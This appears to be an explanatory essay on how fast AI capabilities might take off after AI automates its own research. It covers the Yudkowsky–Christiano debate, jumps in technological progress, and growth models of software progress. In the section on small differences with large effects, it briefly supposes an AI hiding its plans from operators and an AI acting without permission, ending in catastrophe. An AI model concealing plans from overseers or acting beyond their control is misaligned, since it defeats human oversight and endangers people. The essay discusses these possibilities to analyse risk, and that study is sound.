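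The fourfold growth of the brain is the best-known number in the argument, but Yudkowsky thought we could learn very little from it alone. Most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably lies in how their brains work. If a larger brain had been enough, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, because the size of an organ can change quickly. The figure is still evidence against the idea that every step up in intelligence needs many times more hardware, since the step to humans did not require a brain a hundred times larger.

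Yudkowsky also argued from the growth of the brain, which uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that did the old work with less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so he concluded that better designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. In AI, a better algorithm might likewise increase the value of extra computing power.

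Yudkowsky linked the fossil record to takeoff speed by contrasting natural selection, which improved hominid brains from outside, with an AI that redesigns itself. Such an AI would supply its own pressure to improve, and each gain would speed up the next. He interpreted the fossil record as evidence that intelligence rose in proportion to accumulated selection, or somewhat faster. If it rose in proportion, the AI's intelligence would grow exponentially, with a doubling time that can't be inferred from fossils. The doubling time would shrink only if intelligence rose faster than that. If intelligence rose with the square root of accumulated selection, the AI would gain the same amount every year. Nobody has a scale for measuring intelligence from hominid skulls, so the fossil record isn't enough to determine which of these relationships is right.

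*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* converts the argument into calendar time, though it calls the comparison very forced. Evolution took seven million years to go from chimpanzee level to human level, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most major groups of animals appeared. If AI research began in 1955, 1.4% of its history is about a year. AI would make the same transition in that time, too quickly for world output to complete a four-year doubling first. But the estimate depends heavily on the starting point chosen for evolution. Counting from the first primates, roughly 60 million years ago, gives about eight years.

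Yudkowsky himself listed two corrections to the evidence. First, selection for intelligence probably became stronger during hominid history, which could hide diminishing returns. If each improvement took ten times as much selection as the last, but selection also became ten times stronger each time, the improvements would still appear at regular intervals. Second, only species that evolved intelligence can ask how hard the last step was, so every species that asks will find that its own ancestors managed it, however hard it was.

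### How much of the gap is culture

Hanson credits culture for much of human success. People can copy what others have learned and add to it, so a modern engineer draws on thousands of years of discoveries. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their 2008 blog posts, he extended his 1998 argument about small insights in AI to tools in general, and credited most of those insights to large communities of builders and users.

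A simple model illustrates how much of the gap culture could explain. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of know-how and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. The total levels off at two units if that share is 50%, ten if it is 90%, and a hundred if it is 99%. If nothing is lost, the total grows without limit. A species that passes on knowledge a little more reliably than its relatives can therefore end up knowing much more, even if its members are no better at inventing.

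If most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans came from humans starting to accumulate knowledge, this would fit Yudkowsky's claim that small changes can have enormous effects. But it would count against his forecast, because a species can start accumulating knowledge only once, so a further improvement in brain design would not bring another gain of the same size.

Yudkowsky discussed this objection in 2013 and accepted that if people credit part of an achievement, such as nuclear weapons, to writing, they can't also credit that part to larger brains. But he thought the two causes depended on each other. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, he wrote, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also doubted that humans had used up the gains from communication, since people need years to teach a skill that an AI could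 copy whole. He thought humanity might be only 1% of the way past the threshold.

Language models complicate both positions. Developers train them on a large share of all human writing, so they had access to much of human culture long before they could match people at most kinds of work. AI has therefore already gained some of the benefit of accumulated knowledge, over several years. The gains from exact copying may still lie ahead, as Yudkowsky argued, but comparing chimpanzees with humans provides no evidence of how large they would be.

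### What natural selection rewarded

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano called the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, but a weak one. He argued that chimpanzees are bad at science because they were never selected for it. Natural selection favours traits that help an individual leave descendants now, even if a talent for science would help the species much later. Simple changes that would have made apes far better at technology could therefore have gone unused for millions of years.

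The Astral Codex Ten essay compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. When the company creates one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because it had neglected something obvious. AI developers, by contrast, want useful products from the start, so if a simple change would make a system ten times more useful, Christiano expects them to find it early, while the system is still weak. In his view, a "chimp-level" AI would look nothing like a chimpanzee, and its owner could probably have gained a decisive advantage over everyone else in the 2018 world.

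When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the human case in 2021, Christiano also put a limit on how much anyone should learn from it. His explanation was that evolution produced a jump even though intelligence improves as smoothly as other technologies. Before considering humans, someone might give a 30% chance to evolution producing a jump under those conditions. The jump can then be at most 3.3 times as likely if intelligence is unusually prone to jumps, because no probability exceeds 100%. Someone who started with a 10% belief that intelligence is unusually prone to jumps should therefore end with no more than 27%. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away an awkward observation often deserve a low probability to begin with. With 3% instead of 30%, the same calculation allows the 10% belief to rise to as much as 79%.

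His main answer was that evolution didn't select humans for scientific ability either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could also build nuclear power stations. He concluded that some designs that master many subjects at once are only a few changes away from designs that don't. He conceded that the path would look at least somewhat different if people deliberately aimed for general ability, but he saw no reason to assume that developers would pass through a long series of systems that were nearly as general and already very profitable.

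In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply, which he considered influential but barely discussed, and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo questioned whether people will pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. A commenter thought this missed the point, and argued that even developers who searched as clumsily as evolution would make gradual progress as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness, because culture increases usefulness even where it doesn't immediately increase fitness.

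Even if Christiano is right, human evolution shows that a small change can bring large, general gains. But developers who look for such gains from the start may get them one at a time. Current practice partly supports both sides. Developers judge finished systems by their usefulness and train them directly on jobs such as programming. But the first stage of training rewards a language model only for predicting text, and abilities such as translation and arithmetic appeared without anyone selecting for them. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that many abilities had seemed to appear at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's language models.

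### Measuring jumps in years

Human evolution is a single case, while past inventions provide many. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. For each new record, they compared the gain with the earlier rate of progress:

size of jump in years = (new value − last value) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the last value

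For trends that grow by a steady percentage, the researchers applied the same formula to the logarithms of the values. They classed a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to fall well outside it.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are an example of a sudden jump in technological progress. Until the mid-1980s, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had risen by about 0.41 degrees a year. In 1986 the record was about 35 degrees above absolute zero. The next year a new ceramic raised it to about 93, a gain of 58 degrees that would have taken 141 years at the old rate. Since it took only one year, the new record was 140 years ahead of the earlier trend.

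AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Fourteen were both large and robust, and ten events produced them:

| Event | Date | Measure | Approximate jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | 400 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
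| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 years |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 years |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 years |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 years |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | 500 years |
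| Ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 years |

A jump often marked the start of faster progress. After 1987, for example, the superconductor record rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump.

### What the base rate depends on

Large, robust jumps occurred in 32% of the trends, but only about once per thousand years in the average trend. They accounted for 14% of total progress. This last figure is probably the most relevant to takeoff, because human-level ability is one point on the scale of AI progress. If jumps make up 14% of that scale, a point chosen at random has a 14% chance of falling inside one.

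These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Discover, a science magazine, reported that the project offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. Twelve of the project's 38 trends had a large, robust jump. If those twelve were the only ones among 200 comparable trends, the true rate would be 6%. AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound.

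The choice of measure matters at least as much. Over roughly a thousand years before 1945, explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. If the earlier fourfold gain is treated as a steady percentage trend, the 2,250-fold jump to nuclear weapons equals about 5,600 years of progress, fairly close to AI Impacts' figure of 7,000. On a linear trend, it equals three million years. Measured by explosive power per dollar, nuclear weapons may not have been an advance at all, though the evidence on cost is weak.

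The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which fits the earlier ships better. The first transatlantic telegraph was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

AI Impacts found far more jumps in features of products, such as the size of ships, than in measures closer to what a product is for. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. This roughly fits Christiano's argument about evolution, which implies that progress should be smoother on whatever people are trying to improve. The support is modest because the researchers had to decide which measures were mere features, and only six trends measured how well a product did its job.

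Measuring jumps in years of previous progress also makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. A 2.7-fold improvement is a hundred-year jump where progress had been 1% a year, while a 32-fold improvement is only a five-year jump where performance had been doubling every year. A ten-year jump in the faster field would take a thousandfold improvement. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. It also found none in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won the main competition in 2012, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results for comparison. Jumps too small for this test could still matter a great deal during a takeoff.

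The 1919 transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, similar to the fastest ocean liners of the time, but it flew only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes then got faster without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. By the time one could cross without stopping, it was about four times as fast as the ships. AI might have a similarly abrupt effect when it gains the last ability it needs to do research independently. But anyone who had followed the speed and range of aircraft separately could have predicted the jump in 1919.

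### A slightly worse system first

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* used the history of technology more loosely. It argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one would. The most capable systems would therefore arrive in a world that was already changing rapidly.

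The profit motive is important to this case. Suppose a project can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could probably have raised $5 billion to train a less powerful AI that would still transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. A large gap would remain only if investors missed that opportunity.

Christiano gave similar answers to other arguments for a fast takeoff. He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and that systems that take a moderate time to deploy will come before ones that people can deploy at once. He saw no good reason to expect a single missing idea to produce a fast takeoff. He called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule. They used a new source of energy and needed a minimum mass of material to work at all. He said he would be fairly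 persuaded if the case for a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong as the case for one in explosives.

He also expected jumps where little money had gone into a problem. In his view, progress in Go jumped when a large team at the AI company DeepMind took over from individual programmers. He thought that by the time AI could transform the economy, companies would have invested so much that nobody could gain as easily. He told Yudkowsky that he would move closer to the opposing view if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

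### Small differences with large effects

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse system usually comes first, but denied that it must have nearly the same effect. A system with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may have much less than 95% of the ability of one with all 20, and a small gain in ability can greatly change what a system can do in the world. For example, an AI that could hide only 95% of a plan from its operators might do nothing, while one that could hide all of it might act.

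His example for self-improvement was a nuclear reactor, where a small difference in design can determine whether the reaction dies out or grows. If each neutron leads to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, a starting population of 1,000 will have almost completely died out after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it will have grown to about 22 million. However, each doubling at that rate takes about 693 generations, which a reactor gets through quickly because a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If a generation of AI took a week to build, the same doubling would take about 13 years, so crossing the threshold wouldn't be enough to make a takeoff fast.

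Yudkowsky also thought that the smooth, easily measured curves were the wrong ones to watch. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely affects when patients receive it, because approval and production take most of the time. World output could stay close to its trend while AI gained abilities that mattered much more, until some system could act without anyone's permission. In his main scenario, AI kills everyone before growth reaches the extreme rates in Christiano's account.

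He offered several inventions as precedents, arguing that nobody had built an aeroplane that flew 80% slower than the Wright brothers' machine, or launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. These examples are better evidence that inventions can appear suddenly than that they can have sudden effects. The first non-stop Atlantic flight came 16 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and Bitcoin had hardly any economic value in its first year. Nuclear weapons are a much better example, since the first ones destroyed cities within weeks of the first test.

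The two men also disagreed about how well investors can spot the right approach. Yudkowsky thought important advances often come from places where few people are looking, so someone might spend $1 billion on the crucial method before anyone else had spent $100 million. Christiano doubted that such a valuable industry would contain such a neglected method. He added that if the final system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, one built years earlier could have done it in a month, so the earlier system would have started the takeoff. Yudkowsky asked what kind of AI could double the world economy over four years without anyone building a more dangerous one in the meantime.

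### Predictions made in 2021

During the dialogue, Christiano pressed Yudkowsky to say what he expected before a takeoff. One test case was Codex, OpenAI's then-new program for writing computer code.

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | Does not complete such a four-year doubling first |
| A year of 10% world growth before any catastrophe | Very likely | Hard to achieve, but possible |
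| AI's ability at particular tasks | Often moves slowly through the human range | No definite forecast |
| Income from Codex | Reaches a starting point below $10 million a year, then doubles yearly | Five years of stagnation or a huge leap within two would not surprise him |
| The chip maker Nvidia | Loses ground to other companies that benefit from AI | No forecast |

Christiano took more risks, and his forecast about Nvidia failed badly. He based it on his belief that competitors soon catch up with a profitable leader, but Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world. This counts somewhat against the belief, though when Christiano offered to compare Nvidia with the chip manufacturer TSMC, Yudkowsky warned that a prediction about two stocks would be noisy.

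Yudkowsky said his more confident claims were about what happens after AI has passed the early, turbulent stage, so little of his view could be tested before a takeoff. Christiano thought someone who made so few predictions in advance should not claim afterwards that he had been right. They disagreed about whether DeepMind's Go programs had broken the earlier trend, and later made forecasts about how AI would perform at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

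Even on takeoff speed, where they disagreed most, a fast takeoff would be weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view than a slow one would be for Christiano's. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. If Yudkowsky gave it 95%, a fast takeoff would favour his view by less than three to one, while a slow one would favour Christiano's by about thirteen to one.

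## Equations for research that improves the researcher

Unlike arguments from chimpanzees and nuclear weapons, mathematical models of research include a number for how much harder each improvement in AI would be than the one before, which modelers can use to calculate the length of the takeoff. A single exponent in these models represents Hanson's 1998 objection that engineers use up the easy improvements first. Most of the models adapt a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, who wanted to explain why rich countries employed more and more researchers without growing any faster.

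### One equation and four cases

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, research effort grows in proportion to A. But ideas also get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of A multiplies the effort needed for the next 1% gain by 2^b. Then

growth rate of A = k·A/A^b = k·A^(1−b)

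where k sets the initial pace. If b is below 1, better software adds effort faster than the work gets harder, and growth speeds up. If b is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If b is above 1, growth slows down, although all the researchers are machines that keep improving.

Economists usually quote the returns to research, r = 1/b, which is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth therefore speeds up when r is above 1.

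Software that is twice as good grows 2^(1−b) times as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(−(1−b)) times as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, four values of b give the following results:

| b | r | Each doubling takes | Thousandfold gain after | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | Half as long as the last | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 29% less time | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |
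| 0.83 | 1.2 | 11% less time | 12.6 years | 18.3 years |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 19% more time | 49 years | Never |

When b = 0, no doubling takes more work than the last, which is the case in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. When r = 1.2, growth in the equation still goes to infinity, but the first thousandfold gain takes more than twelve years, which would be a soft takeoff.

A forecaster can't get a takeoff speed from r alone. The length of the first doubling matters as much. If it takes a month instead of two years, every time in the table shrinks 24-fold, and the case with r = 1.2 reaches infinity in about nine months. Takeoff speed also depends on how much work researchers duplicate. If twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast, r = 2 leads to infinity in 12.6 years instead of 6.8.

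Any such series would stop before infinity, because chips can do only so much and the best possible software would leave nothing to improve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a limit that might take effect earlier: the generation time, or the time it takes to design, train and start using each new AI. He shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, no matter how much each generation adds.

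Suppose that b is 0, that each generation doubles A, and that none can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, but every later one also takes three. A thousandfold gain then takes 63 months instead of 48, and growth settles at 16-fold a year. Ord thinks a real explosion might follow a similar course, with a period of rising growth rates, then a steady but much faster exponential, then a plateau. He also warns against reading too much into rising growth rates. If growth is 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the curve never reaches infinity, even though its start looks like that of a curve that does.

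### Why Yudkowsky asked for measured returns

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the 2013 paper with Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees, is largely about the quantity that r measures. Yudkowsky called it the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to make larger, faster or better-designed minds. Good had assumed that this return would be high enough for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought the assumption was plausible but needed evidence.

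Yudkowsky thought that people on both sides already relied on return curves they hadn't written down. Someone who points out that chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating is assuming a different curve from someone who points to the rapid success of humans. Yudkowsky proposed that each side state its curve as a formal model and say which historical observations would rule it out. For example, a curve steep enough to make self-improvement explode also has to be compatible with the course of human evolution and the history of computer hardware.

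This was a large change from 1998, when he told Hanson that no past case of growing intelligence was relevant. But he left fitting the curves as an open problem. Later researchers took up part of the proposal by measuring returns in the history of software. They mostly ignored evolution, where nobody can count the research effort.

### Davidson's model of money, chips and software

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy treats takeoff as a distance in effective compute, covered at a changing speed. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Davidson's central guess was that training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 operations with 2020 methods, and that training one able to do 20% of those tasks would take ten thousand times less. He defines takeoff as the time the largest training runs take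 to cross that gap.

Training runs get larger because companies spend more, chips get cheaper, and algorithms improve. As AI takes over more tasks in the model, it raises the income available for investment and does more of the research on chips and algorithms, so all three trends speed up during the takeoff. Limited money can slow this growth, because spending can't keep multiplying once it takes up a large share of the world economy.

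Effective compute has to grow about 21-fold a year on average to cross a 10,000-fold gap in three years, roughly Davidson's median. At that pace a 100-fold gap would take a year and a half, and a millionfold gap four and a half years. The width of the gap is therefore one of the most important inputs, but Davidson could not measure it, because in 2023 no AI could do 20% of cognitive work. He had to rely on judgement, and the simulations can't correct that judgement if it is wrong.

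### Software on its own

Building a chip factory takes years, but a company can copy new software to all its machines in hours. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) therefore asked whether software could improve explosively without more chips. They considered an AI that can run the whole process of developing its successor, from choosing research questions to training the finished system, and concluded that it could plausibly overcome diminishing returns.

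They considered two obstacles. Training a large AI from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often takes a lot of computing power. They argued that better algorithms have made both training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so each could get faster as the software improved. This works only while they can still be shortened, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum, after which the rest of the loop can't speed up without limit.

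Davidson and Thomas Houlden followed with a model of how fast and how large the explosion might be. It has three main inputs:

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress once AI does all the research | 2 to 32 times | Estimates of what a very large AI workforce would add |
| r at that point | 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2 | Past software progress, mainly in computer vision |
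| Remaining room for improvement | 6 to 16 factors of ten | Comparison with the brain, and experts' guesses |

"How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" uses many random draws to estimate about a 60% chance that software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. The paper counts a year of overall AI progress, including the part that now comes from additional chips, as roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency.

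A simple calculation shows how much depends on r. Suppose software efficiency now doubles every eight months and full automation makes progress eight times faster, so that the next doubling takes one month. If r then stays constant and no limit intervenes, the gains take this long:

| r | Three years of progress (1,000-fold) | Ten years of progress (10 billionfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 years | 139 years |
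| 1.2 | 6 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

Values of 0.8 and 1.2 are both well inside the published range, but ten years of progress would take about 140 years with r = 0.8 and less than a year with r = 1.2. Above 1.2, r matters much less, because the first few doublings take up most of the time. A large immediate speed-up can partly make up for a low r, but only at first. If progress became 32 times faster instead of eight, all these times would be four times shorter. With r = 0.8, three years of progress would then take six months, but ten years of progress would still take about 35 years.

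### Estimating r from past progress

If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates for some time, r is the first rate divided by the second. For example, if both triple every year, r is 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated that the efficiency of running AI on a fixed set of tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is about 1.07.

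Tadepalli compared this figure with earlier estimates, including those Ege Erdil and colleagues based on computer chess and those Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill based on language models and computer vision.

| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | Not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
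| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Five of the six ranges include 1. The exception is the range for language models, the most relevant field, but this one favourable result is weak support because another estimate based mostly on language models is centred almost exactly on the threshold. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range, each doubling takes 2.3 times as long as the one before and progress soon fades, while at the top each takes about a third less time than the one before.

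The ranges are wide mainly because researchers disagree about how fast AI software has improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3-fold a year for pretraining, the first stage of training, and of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model. Another study of pretraining found 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If research effort tripled every year, the lowest of these estimates gives an r of 0.4 and the highest an r of 2.1.

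Nobody is sure how to measure research effort either. Staff numbers are easy to find but leave out the chips that researchers use. Cunningham and colleagues would count researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI assistants, and weight each by its share of spending. The companies don't publish those shares, so the economists had to assume that effort, like efficiency, had tripled every year, which puts r at exactly 1.

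### Room left for improvement

Forecasters have historical data on r but very little on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. In an online exchange about the Davidson and Houlden paper, one critic wrote that the paper contained no evidence, not even an informal argument, about the limits that determine the size of an explosion. The critic thought the paper's technical detail would lead casual readers to overestimate the evidence behind its forecast.

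Davidson disagreed, citing several kinds of evidence. Past progress suggests that r may already be below 1, in which case an explosion would be small. Ten orders of magnitude is a large gain compared with machine learning's progress so far, and more than many other technologies have gained in total, so even if r starts above 1, it could well fall below 1 along the way. The paper also estimated how far the first fully automated researchers would be from the brain's efficiency. It then considered possible gains beyond that level, since, for instance, a person learns from few examples and much of what a person experiences is irrelevant to any given job. For some possible gains, Davidson asked people with relevant expertise to guess the size.

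He admitted that these guesses were "particularly untrustworthy", but thought they contained some information, since the interviews might have turned up nothing beyond the level of the brain. He removed "exactly" from the paper's description of the explosion's size and agreed to add warnings about guesswork. In reply to another reader, he accepted that the true uncertainty about the limit was much wider than the range in the simulations.

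The critic was too harsh in saying there was no evidence, because an r below 1, or one that soon falls below it, does limit the size of an explosion. But most of Davidson's evidence concerns how an explosion might end early. The upper part of his range depends on guesses about minds that nobody has built. Another commenter objected that the most uncertain input mattered most, since it could make the difference between slightly better software engineering and machines that surpass people at everything.

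That objection is stronger for the size of the explosion than for its speed. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, software improves a millionfold in a little over eight months. A limit ten billion times higher than that takes only one month more to reach. A forecaster who doesn't know the limit can still estimate roughly how long an explosion would last, but not whether it would end near human level or far above it.

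Even if we knew the limit on efficiency, we would not know how intelligent the resulting AI would be. Ord points out that these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in its quality. Ten million copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would have. He considers such models a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But some skills might stop improving however much labour is available, particularly where no automatic test can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

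### Whether scarce computing power caps the gains

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If an intelligence explosion multiplies the researchers but not the chips, millions of automated researchers could end up waiting for the same machines. How much this slows them depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose thinking and computing power contribute equally to research at the start, and thinking then grows without limit while computing power stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, research effort can at most double. If σ is 0.8, it can rise at most 16-fold, and if σ is 0.9, at most 512-fold. If σ is 1 or above, there is no cap. A cap rules out infinite growth, but a 500-fold increase in research effort could still produce a very fast takeoff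 before the cap mattered.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying far more computing power per researcher, the two are good substitutes, whereas a nearly unchanged mix means that research needs both together.

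On this test σ was 2.58, so computing power would not cap the gains. But the leading models grew enormously during the same years. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, a researcher needs more computing power each year to run the same number of experiments. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute nothing.

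The data are too limited to show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. The companies did not report how much computing power they used for research, so the economists assumed it was always a third of what was used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant. If it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, and the one that allows for larger models could be badly wrong.

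Those who expect an explosion have two main replies. The first is that AI researchers could choose and design their experiments better, and learn more from small ones. The second, which Eth and Davidson make, is that more efficient algorithms would let them run more experiments on the same chips. This second reply is weaker if the experiments have to keep up with the leading model. A better algorithm then makes that model more powerful by the same factor, so the number of full-sized experiments the chips can support does not change.

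The study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which found faster progress in large models than in small ones, suggests that some improvements help only when developers also use more computing power. Past efficiency gains may therefore overstate what better software could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms raise an AI's ability only up to a limit set by the computing power used to train it. Beyond that limit, an automated laboratory could keep inventing better algorithms without producing a better AI.

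### When AI can do only some of the work

The equation at the start of this section assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli modelled the period before that, when AI can do some research tasks and people must do the rest. Because the tasks depend on each other, the ones left to people become the bottleneck. Here σ describes how well one task can replace another. At the model's central value for σ, automating half the tasks could raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour.

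In this model, an explosion happens only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough and also becomes more efficient fast enough at the tasks it already does. If only efficiency improves, the tasks people still do limit progress, and if AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more and more work.

Tadepalli expressed both requirements as returns that must exceed 1. The central estimates were 3.45 for taking over new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, the latter as shown in the table of estimates. Both requirements held in 49% of 200,000 random draws. Tadepalli cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since the input ranges only summarize published evidence. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments and training, so it doesn't account for the objections about scarce computing power.

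The share of draws that end in an explosion is less useful than the breakdown of what drives it. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

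The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, also models partial automation. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from superhuman programming to superintelligence within a year. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the separate calculations behind that scenario with a single model of timelines and takeoff. In the model, AI first automates all coding. It then automates research taste, the forecasters' term for the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them, and finally reaches superintelligence.

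Treating taste separately addresses part of the computing bottleneck, because a researcher with better taste gets more out of each experiment. Much as in the simple equation, whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how fast taste improves compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project expected full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had predicted. A large part of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

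A more detailed model can go wrong in more ways. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures model has 33 parameters. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, offered an alternative with eight. It objected mainly to the AI Futures model's parameter for whether each doubling in the length of the tasks that AI can complete is easier than the last. Changing that parameter alone could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The date also affects takeoff, because a laboratory automated in 2049 would probably start with far more chips.

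### Inputs measured while people did the research

All these models have to extrapolate from a period in which people did most or all of the research. The record of that research is long for some inputs, but others have hardly any data.

| Input | What it mainly determines | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| r | Whether progress speeds up or fades | Past software progress, mostly by human researchers |
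| Immediate speed-up | How long the first doublings take | Judgement, and reports from partly automated work |
| Room for improvement | How far an explosion goes | Comparisons with the brain and experts' guesses |
| Substitution between thinking and experiments | Whether computing power caps the gains | 27 observations from before AI did much research |
| Gap between 20% and full automation | Length of takeoff in Davidson's 2023 model | Judgement |

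Even r, the best-measured of these, might change when AI takes over the research. The estimates of r come from a history in which companies hired more people and bought more chips at the same time. In a software-only explosion, the number of researchers could rise a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, and no company has ever done research that way. The estimates also cover far smaller gains than the forecasts do. At threefold a year, software becomes about 60,000 times more efficient in a decade, but the Davidson and Houlden range for the remaining efficiency gains starts at a millionfold.

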